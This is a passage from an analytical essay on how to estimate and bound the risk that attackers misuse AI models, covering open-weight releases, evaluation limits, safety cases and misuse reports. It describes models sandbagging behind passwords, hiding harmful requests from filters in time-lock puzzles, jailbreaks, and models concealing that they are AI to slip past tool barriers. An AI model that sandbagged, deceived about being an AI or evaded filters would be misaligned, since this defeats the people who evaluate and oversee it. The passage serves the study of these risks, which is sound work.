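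Which of these measures matters depends on how high a chance of success a claim allows. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, an attacker who makes seven attempts is more likely than not to succeed. But ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. Even reliable success in this undefended simulation would be evidence only about attacks on small, poorly protected networks.

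For many attackers, the practical gap is probably smaller than the one in the table. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker who cannot get past the American companies' safeguards may already get more help from an open model.

### Rebuilding a tool that its developer withholds

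Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can build their own. Wallace and colleagues could reasonably assume that their attacker could not train gpt-oss from scratch, because large language models are expensive to train, but many specialised biological tools are far cheaper to train. Some developers keep these tools private to sell them or to prevent misuse. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes granting access according to a tool's risk and a user's legitimacy.

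*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild three biological tools from published descriptions. Each agent received either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, along with training data and 12 hours on one modest graphics chip, but had no internet access. The researchers scored one function of each rebuilt tool against the original, with 100 per cent meaning equal performance. The table gives the best average any agent achieved over three attempts.

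| Tool | Function tested | From the abstract | From the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed private tool | Generating chemically valid molecules | 102% | 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | Designing a sequence for a given protein shape | 101% | 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating protein structures | 20% | 23% | $31 |

The last row leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 100 per cent by copying known structures. The remaining attempts on RFdiffusion3 produced unnatural structures, and the researchers counted none as a clear success. The tool's official code also scored zero when the researchers trained it for 12 hours on the same chip, so the agents may have needed more computing power, more skill or both.

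The results for the other two tools are less alarming than they look. All four agents matched the private tool at generating valid molecules, which suggests the test was easy. ProteinMPNN was a harder test, but its code is public, and an AI judge found signs in 17 of 24 attempts that the agents had remembered details. The study therefore gives good evidence that agents can cheaply reproduce some functions of a tool, but little evidence that they can reproduce a whole tool whose code they have never seen.

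Keeping a method's details secret also seems to achieve little. On ProteinMPNN, having the full paper raised the agents' average score only from about 85 to 92 per cent. But the agents had the training data, and the study did not test them without it, so its findings apply to an attacker who already has the data or can easily get it. This supports restricting the most dangerous data, as does Maiwald and colleagues' finding that their protein models learned little about one family of viruses from data on others.

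How well controls on a tool work also depends on which general-purpose models attackers can use. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in the test, but Kimi K3 averaged 92 per cent on ProteinMPNN when working from the full paper. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers built into the tools to keep out AI agents were also ineffective, largely because several leading models concealed or misrepresented the fact that they were AI systems.

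### Naming the attacker in the release debate

Some disagreements over open weights disappear once people specify which attacker they mean. One person may argue that an open model's safeguards are worthless and another that most users will never remove them. Both can be right, because the safeguards may stop a casual user who downloads the official version, but not an expert who removes them or a novice who finds the expert's altered copy. Similarly, Kimi K3 can be far behind the best closed models and still be dangerous to a small company with poor security.

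The companies are also less divided than the debate suggests. Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). They still differ in emphasis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more cautious. In September, Anthropic argued that Z.ai's newer model GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. An indexed claim can help in such arguments about particular models by specifying, for instance, whether GLM-5.3 lets a criminal with $1,000 do something that GLM-5.2 did not.

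This is the marginal-risk argument for release. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, since another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. The argument is sound for a single release but can fail over a series. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point over the one before, ten releases raise it by 10 points, yet every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

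The argument also applies to models that do not exist yet. Suppose a model would raise attackers' chance of success by 2 percentage points, 60 people a year would try to misuse it, and another developer will release an equally capable model in five months. Publishing now would help about 25 attempts, adding half a success on average. If nobody else ever released such a model, the extra successes would continue for as long as people kept trying. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on what other developers will do. Webster observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese companies have kept releasing open models but that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. A developer who publishes because it wrongly expects others to do so cannot undo the release.

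Even a short delay may be useful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. If defenders can fix many flaws in five months, the same open model does less harm when it arrives, but the delay only postpones the harm if the flaws remain.

Open weights help defenders too. Organisations can run an open model without sending their data to its developer, adapt it to their needs, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. Zhang doubts that these benefits will outweigh the help to attackers in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to guard against them all. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the same view for the short term. An indexed claim covers only what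 attackers can do, so it cannot settle this dispute.

Other arguments for openness don't depend on marginal risk. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* defends them as a way for activists to resist authoritarian governments. Two people could agree on how much a model would help every kind of attacker and still disagree about releasing it, because one is more worried than the other about a few companies or governments controlling the best models.

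## What supports a claim about every attacker in a class

An indexed claim covers every strategy open to the attackers in its class, including strategies that nobody has thought of yet. Testers can try only some of them. If T is the set of strategies they try, then

max over s in T of Pr(s achieves H) ≤ max over s in S(A, M) of Pr(s achieves H)

Tests measure the left-hand side, but the claim sets a limit on the right-hand side.

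A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence against the claim than a failed attack is for it. If a developer claims that the chance of harm is zero, one success disproves the claim. If the claim allows a 1 per cent chance, one success in five runs of a single strategy is still strong evidence against it, because a strategy with at most a 1 per cent chance of success would succeed at least once in five runs less than 5 per cent of the time. Failures support the claim only to the extent that the search for successful strategies was thorough.

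Statistics can account for bad luck in testing a strategy, but however often that strategy fails, testers learn little about any other. As an invented example, suppose only one of 1,000 possible approaches works. Testers who try 50 at random will miss it 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker who reads about it on a forum can use it the same day.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case in which an evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have wrongly reported that a model lacked a capability. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks on weakened versions of the cipher AES. The model at first replied that this was impossible. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on the problem and need a lot of prompting, and later sent a few more short messages urging it to look for something worth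 publishing. After about a billion tokens and $100,000, the model had an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling that was 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. The researcher's messages encouraged the model but contained no cryptographic ideas.

### What stands in for a proof

AI evaluators have no reduction to a well-studied hard problem, so they try to search harder than an attacker would. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* starts from what it calls a naive argument: if the developer's own staff cannot use the model to cause a harmless stand-in for the harm, an outsider will not be able to cause the real thing. Because an outsider may put in much more effort, the paper proposes giving testers of safeguards advantages that attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser ones. People who test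 physical safes are given the drawings for the same reason.

For tests of ability, the paper discusses putting in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for the quality of that effort, but describes this as probably too conservative. That judgment may be right for claims about states, since few developers could outspend one. It seems too pessimistic for claims about lone novices, since a company's experts can easily outdo one amateur. But if those experts fail, their failure supports only a limit on absolute success, not on uplift, because uplift doesn't necessarily rise with skill.

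Safety margins allow for improvements that testers have missed. Developers can set an alarm below the real danger threshold, with the margin measured in months of progress or in computing power, so that they have time to prepare safeguards. But nobody can calculate the right margin for an unknown technique. A margin that allowed for a twofold gain, for example, would not have covered the gains of up to twentyfold that better tools and prompting have brought on hacking tasks.

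Testers can also extrapolate from results at budgets they can afford. Suppose they can spend $1,000 on a task, the attacker has $50,000, and each doubling of the budget has so far added 5 percentage points to the success rate. The attacker's budget is between five and six doublings larger, which would add about 28 points if the trend continued. This method fails when no run within the testers' budget succeeds, as with runs of 10 million tokens on AISI's simulated network attack. Google DeepMind's paper recommends scoring milestones within a task, which can reveal progress before the first complete success.

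Independent teams reduce the risk that everyone overlooks the same thing. If each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding a working strategy, four independent teams will all miss it about 6 per cent of the time. Teams with the same training and tools will all miss it more often, because they tend to overlook the same strategies. Google DeepMind's paper therefore recommends separating the people who attack safeguards from those who build them. A second AI agent can help even when it is a copy of the same model as the first. In another of Anthropic's cryptography projects, one agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible and a second agent made it work.

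### The inability argument, step by step

A safety case should make these inferences explicit. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government institute now called AISI wrote the template, which breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result can support the narrowest.

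| Step | Example from the template | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall claim | The model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| Scenario | It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Whether the chosen scenarios include the easiest routes to harm |
| Stand-in tasks | Exercises in finding software flaws and exploiting them | Whether a model that fails the exercises would also fail to help in a real attack |
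| Test method | Automated runs, runs with human hints, or trials with human users | Whether attackers would work in some other way |
| Result | The model scores no higher than the apprentice | Whether the testers got the best out of the model |

Only the last row contains a measurement. The rows above it link the measurement to real-world attackers, and each link depends partly on expert opinion. Goemans and colleagues list ways the links could fail, which they call *defeaters*. For example, a company eager to release its model might choose tasks that the model does badly on, or a state might have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than anything the testers have.

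The template assumes some claims without evidence. One is that its list of relevant aspects of the stand-in tasks is complete. Another is that the only two main reasons a score can understate a model's ability are too little effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. A claim about every attacker depends on assumptions like these, because if the list omits a strategy, nobody has tested it.

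For new kinds of cyberattack, the template has the developer watch for such attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary, instead of relying on tests. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work for a model that people have already downloaded.

They propose that developers test at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is reasonable if the model has to supply most of the skill, but less convincing for attackers who already have it, since a model that cannot turn a beginner into an apprentice may still save an expert months of work.

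The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities. If an argument has five steps and each is independently 90 per cent likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is about 59 per cent. If a step fails, the conclusion might still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 account has much the same structure and describes the difficulties openly. To test whether a model could meaningfully help an amateur build a biological weapon, someone must first decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Testers can't let an amateur try to build one, so they may use written questions about parts of the process instead. The less a test resembles the real task, the more the case depends on someone's judgment that results on the two are correlated. Google DeepMind also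 says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A tester's search can also fail because the model conceals what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model might do this to avoid being restricted, or a dishonest developer might train it to. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this kind of deception.

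In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to find the two sandbaggers without knowing the password. After 160 hours working on transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity, it identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labelled the remaining three models as sandbaggers.

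The team then had another 80 hours and could now also train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. The same training sometimes also improved the models that weren't sandbagging, which made it hard to tell the two groups apart. A developer trying to rule out danger doesn't have to tell them apart, because it needs to know the highest score a model can reach, regardless of why the model scored lower before.

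The method is limited in practice because the example has to come from the same kind of task. Training on other tasks did not work, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. In the game, the examples came from a stronger model, but a developer testing its own best model may have nothing stronger. The developer would then need human experts to write correct answers, and for some dangerous tasks nobody knows the answer or should write it down.

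Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same base model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Their result supports including this kind of training in any rule-out, but it can't guarantee that the training has brought out all of a model's capabilities.

### When no filter can be good enough

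If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer's claim depends on safeguards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on it. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, in a prompt that looks like any other. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the hidden request.

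The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary widely, and that the filter is much weaker than the model. Companies often have reason to use such a weak filter, because one as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. Ball and colleagues prove similar results for filters that check answers, even filters that run for longer than the model, but for those results they assume that harm is hard to recognise.

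These theorems prove that unfilterable models exist, though Ball and colleagues admit that the ones they construct are contrived. The theorems don't show that the filters on Claude or GPT are useless, or that an ordinary criminal could get past them this way. But a developer can't argue that every model must have a good enough filter that uses little compute, and that engineers only have to find it. The theorems also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't rule out safeguards that use its internal activity.

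### Friends, foes and the missing key

Even a perfect filter would need to know which requests to block, and the same request can come from an attacker or from someone preparing a defence. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give a mild example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it declined. When they said that a coworker might try this on them and asked what to look out for, it gave them a list that would be just as useful to a bully.

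In October, they examined whether a cleverer answer could help only the defender. They modeled a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a guard choosing which doors to watch and a burglar choosing which to try. Each side's best plan is the mix of choices that does best against the strongest possible opponent. In a large contest, both sides may lack the computing power to find their best plans, so an AI gives advice that both can read.

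There is a proof that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best plan, it also lets the attacker work out his, provided he is at least as capable as she is. He first uses the advice to find her plan. He then identifies which of his choices do best against it and solves a set of linear equations to find how often to make each one. Solving those equations is thought to be much easier, at least with many processors, than finding a best plan from scratch.

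The theorem covers almost all contests of this type, but real conflicts rarely fit the type exactly. It also does not imply that public advice leaves the defender worse off. Her best plan guarantees her a certain average result whatever the attacker does, even if he reads the plan. The people more at risk are those who never see the advice or cannot act on it. The theorem concerns advice that is as helpful as possible in every case. In a variant where the AI knows facts that both sides lack, Mattsson and colleagues found contests in which revealing only some of the facts helped the defender without helping the attacker.

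The result depends on the AI being unable to tell attackers from defenders. In encryption, a secret key separates the intended reader from everyone else. Anyone may know the method and see the encrypted message, but only someone with the key can read it. If the defender had such a key, the AI could encrypt its advice to her, a case Mattsson and colleagues explicitly exclude. A public chatbot has no equivalent of this key, since an attacker can type anything a defender can.

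Anthropic's list of approved Mythos users partly fills the gap, because an approved account works somewhat like a key. A claim about attackers then also depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants and how well approved users protect their accounts. Secrets can also help attackers. Ball and colleagues prove that if a corrupted model shares a secret with malicious users, even a much more powerful filter cannot detect their prompts.

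### Security games for AI

In March 2026, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, defined security games for AI systems directly. In outline, a game runs as follows:

1. *Training.* The referee trains a model. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker may tamper with the training data, inspect the finished model or only send it questions.
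2. *Attack.* The attacker chooses a prompt and, in some versions, other text for the model to read with it.
3. *Result.* The model answers, and the attacker wins if the answer breaks a rule that defines acceptable answers.

If p is the chance of an acceptable answer when nobody is attacking,

advantage = Pr(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

If a system gives bad answers 2 per cent of the time without an attack and an attacker can raise this to 10 per cent, the attacker's advantage is 8 percentage points. A system is secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. Advantage is relative to the system's ordinary failure rate, whereas uplift is relative to what the attacker could do without the model.

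Villa and colleagues prove that a system built from secure modules can itself be secure. Suppose one module proposes answers and another accepts or rejects them. If each is secure for its own rule, such as usefulness for one and harmlessness for the other, the combination is secure for both rules. They also show that a standard definition of confidentiality for training data conflicts with usefulness. The definition requires that nobody can tell which of two examples the model learned from, so a model that meets it cannot learn to distinguish cats from dogs.

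Neither theorem shows that any existing model is secure. The first assumes that the modules are secure, and the games assume a rule for acceptable answers. Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for general-purpose systems. The games do specify the access mode, as an indexed claim should. But they limit attackers only to "efficient" computation in the asymptotic sense, which doesn't separate a budget of $1,000 from one of $1 million.

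### Whether the comparison with cryptography survives

A critic might conclude that AI developers should stop borrowing from cryptography, since they have neither its proofs nor its keys. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason. Secure computer systems usually rely on a few verifiable components that behave the same way every time. If a language model correctly denies access 99 per cent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 per cent, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences built on such a model may be impossible.

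But cryptographic guarantees also allow a small chance of failure, and their proofs start from assumptions that people believe mainly because years of attacks have failed. AI has recently weakened some of that evidence. HAWK, a quantum-resistant digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The attack cut the expected work to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

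Broader assumptions have also turned out to be false, with less practical effect. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly the work of solving certain logic puzzles must grow with their size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new method still amounts to trying every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, including every puzzle that could fit in a computer's memory.

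Anthropic's November attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's new encryption standards, was similar. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the current standards, vastly more than older attacks need. In both cases, a general claim about how the work grows with problem size failed, but claims about particular sizes and budgets held. Claims that give specific numbers can also fail, as one did for HAWK.

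In *What AI Cannot Solve*, Yue Zhang (2026) points out that the definitions of cryptography already cover attackers who use AI, and that the assumptions need constant reassessment to check that they are still believable. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review group, who wants considerable resources put into attacking today's assumptions and finding sturdier ones.

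Both fields infer that something is hard from failed attempts to do it. They differ in this respect only in degree, but the difference is very large. Researchers have attacked the same AES since 2001, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within about three months, and failed attempts against one version are weak evidence about the next. Cryptographers can also leave much larger margins. An attack that normally takes 2¹²⁸ steps would still take 2¹⁰² after an improvement as large as the one against HAWK. In AISI's example of a hacking agent, only 25 times as many tokens raised the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent.

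The lack of a secret key is a difference in kind from cryptography, and more testing will not supply one. The difference in outcomes is probably also one of kind that testing cannot remove. Anyone can check whether an attack has recovered a secret key, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer gave meaningful help with a weapon. A developer can therefore state a claim in the form cryptographers use, but is not justified in being as confident in it as they are.

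Developers could also copy how cryptographers treat failed attacks. Anthropic found no better attack on *unstructured* lattices, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The group asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. The same details would make a rule-out far more informative. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether testers who found no dangerous ability searched with a billion tokens or for a single afternoon.

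## From indexed claims to release decisions and rules

An indexed claim limits what one class of attackers can gain from a model. Someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much harm all the classes together might add. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers for each class and adds up the results:

added harm per year = sum over classes of (attempts per year × uplift × harm per success)

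Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make 1,000 attempts a year and a model raises their chance of success on each by 0.1 percentage points. Experts make 5 attempts a year, and the model raises their chance by 10 points. The model then adds 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 success a year among novices and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 among experts. If every success does the same harm, the novices add twice as much harm as the experts, so a developer who looks only at the class with the largest uplift can overlook the class that adds the most harm. If an expert's success did four times as much harm as a novice's, the experts would add twice as much harm as the novices.

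This sum counts only people who would have tried anyway. A model may also tempt more people to try, or make each success more harmful. A fuller version compares the two situations directly. If n, p and h are the attempts, chance of success and harm per success in a class, with 1 for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it:

added harm per year = sum over classes of (n₁ × p₁ × h₁ − n₀ × p₀ × h₀)

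Suppose the novices' chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and another 500 novices now decide to try. The newcomers add 500 × 0.002 = 1 success, as many as the model adds among the original 1,000, so the simple sum would miss half of the effect.

### The number that testing cannot supply

Tests of a model can at best measure uplift, and cannot measure how many people want to cause harm. Even uplift is hard to measure when it is small. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

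A decision-maker can partly avoid this problem by working out how many attempts would make a release unacceptable. Suppose a government would tolerate at most one added success in ten years, and the developer has good evidence that the model raises a novice's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The risk from novices is then acceptable if they make fewer than 100 attempts a year. Police and intelligence agencies may be unable to say whether the true number is 3 or 30, but they may be confident that it is below 100. If they are not, a more precise uplift study would not settle the matter.

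### Who tries

Companies that host models see some of the attempts to misuse them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons.

| Research | User | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
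| Enhancing the chikungunya virus | Customer of a platform that served dozens of life scientists | Blocked the requests, after which the platform sent similar ones to more permissive models |
| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Customer of a reseller | None, and Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
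| Venom molecules, mainly as possible medicines | Researcher in a state-supported programme | Little |
| Redesigned toxins | Researcher in a national programme, who had Claude keep descriptions of the agents vague | Little |

None of these five users was a novice. Anthropic says its classifier largely let the last two projects through by design, because the company had built it to keep novices away from known weapons. Even if a claim that the classifier worked against novices had been true, a reader could not have inferred anything from it about these five people.

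It is unclear whether any of the five scientists belongs in the risk sum. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines and medicines. The number of expert attempts that one company found in nine months could therefore range from zero, if all five were doing legitimate work, to five, if all were working for weapons programmes.

Intent is usually clearer in hacking. Anthropic reported that in 2025 a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who, also in 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. By September 2026, Anthropic had described similar campaigns by a hacktivist,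 criminals and a state espionage operator, and had concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Some of these attackers used stolen access keys, one for about three weeks. An attacker's budget in an indexed claim should therefore include computing they can steal.

Detected cases show that some kinds of people try, but they are a poor guide to how many. Five cases imply about ten attempts if a company detects half of all attempts, but about 500 if it detects one in a hundred. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and says they are not typical. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

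The cases a company finds also differ from those it misses. Anthropic observes that people who state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while careful users ask questions that each look innocent. Some users reach Claude through services that keep no records of conversations. The company also cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. One military researcher in its report used such a model alongside Claude.

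Finally, records of misuse rarely show uplift. Anthropic judged from the conversations that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited help, mostly with clerical work and study design. That judgment is reasonable, but nobody observed the same researcher working without Claude. Even a known failure is hard to interpret. A weapons group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Without Claude, the group might have failed sooner, later or not at all.

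### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them at AISI, proposes a method for estimating risk from a red team's results. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

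1. *Requests.* Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need.
2. *Red-teaming.* Testers try to get each request answered. The developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each amount of time, with partial credit for answers less useful than those of the unguarded model.
3. *Bans.* Testers keep their accounts when they are caught, but the developer adds the time a ban would have cost them. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.
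4. *Risk.* The developer combines these times with estimates of how long novices persist and how likely they are to succeed.

The last step uses this formula:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how attempts are spread over different lengths of time. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates the risk with the guarded model and subtracts the risk with no model.

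This method treats safeguards as delaying attackers without stopping them. If a novice needs 10 weeks to reach a certain chance of success with the unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 10, the novice needs 20 weeks to reach the same chance. Safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up before then.

The table gives an invented example with 50 attempts a year, in which safeguards double the time that any amount of progress takes.

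| Situation | Chance of success in 40 attempts of 10 weeks | Chance of success in 10 attempts of 20 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 3% | 0.7 |
| Model without safeguards | 5% | 12% | 3.2 |
| Model with safeguards | 2% | 5% | 1.3 |

The model adds 2.5 successes a year without safeguards and 0.6 with them. This calculation converts a red team's hours into added successes per year, which a developer can compare with a limit on acceptable risk.

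Specialists, rather than the red team, have to supply most of the inputs by estimating the number of attempts, the damage, how long novices persist and how often they succeed without AI. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious assumptions, but warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

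The formula can also overstate how well safeguards work. If evading them takes long enough, the formula gives novices with the model a lower chance of success than novices without it, as if those with the model would never give up on it and go back to the internet. A cautious developer would not let the estimate fall below the chance of success without the model.

After release, testers keep looking for new jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices already at work needed time to benefit. They acknowledge that a month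 would be too slow for a harm that takes only days to carry out.

The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak attracts no additional attackers. That seems optimistic, since news of a working method could prompt more people to try.

The safety case depends most on the claim that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route. The evidence offered is expert judgement about the results of capability tests. Anthropic's five scientists are a reason to doubt that a developer could make the same claim about a leading model today. A complete estimate would need a separate calculation for experts, with different requests and testers and probably much longer attempts.

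### A model of lone bioterrorists

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) builds an estimate from several classes of attackers. The estimate covers individuals and very small groups who might cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. It excludes state attackers and agents such as anthrax. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, drew the inputs from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

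The scenario involves a future AI system that has no added safeguards and meets two conditions. In a randomised trial, it enables another 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make influenza virus, and an expert panel judges that the attack plans it helps to write are satisfactory.

| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
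|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able to make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million able, today | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million able, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Righetti then allows for attackers who are caught or stopped, assumes that about 20 per cent of attacks would grow into an epidemic, and estimates that each epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

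| Result | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. Expected deaths are averaged over many years with no epidemic and a rare year with a catastrophic one. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

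Multiplying the inputs for each class shows where the added risk comes from. Without subtracting people who are caught, the table implies about 0.017 attempts a year today by people able to make a virus, or one every 59 years. PhDs account for roughly half of them. With AI, there are about 0.19 a year, or one every five years. PhDs then account for less than a tenth, and science and engineering graduates for about 70 per cent. A developer who tested only PhDs would see their ability double but miss most of the added risk.

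About half of that increase comes from the assumption that AI doubles the share of able non-PhDs who try. Without this assumption, attempts would rise to about 0.10 a year instead of 0.19. A laboratory trial could check whether another 10 per cent of graduates can make a virus, but not whether AI would double the share who try.

Active Site's trial is some evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of this scenario, since even the top of its interval, 6.9 points, is below the 10 that Righetti requires. Newer models may do better.

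With AI, the upper estimate of deaths is about 250 times the lower one. The proportional increase is probably more reliable than either total, because an error in the number of people with murderous intent affects both scenarios. If that number were ten times too high, both totals would be too high, but the risk would still rise about sevenfold. The proportional increase is useful for comparing safeguards or models, but it isn't enough to judge whether a release is acceptable, since seven times a negligible risk may still be negligible.

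Jackson and colleagues recommend a related approach, the *Bayesian network*, for cyberattacks. Analysts draw the factors that lead to harm as linked boxes and estimate how likely each factor is, given the ones before it. When they get new evidence about one factor, such as a test score or a reported attack, they update their estimates for the rest. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with phishing, where criminals send large numbers of deceptive messages. Phishing attacks are much more common than bioterrorist attacks, so analysts can check at least some estimates against records.

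### What rules and guidance require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that the law's requirements for these models would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

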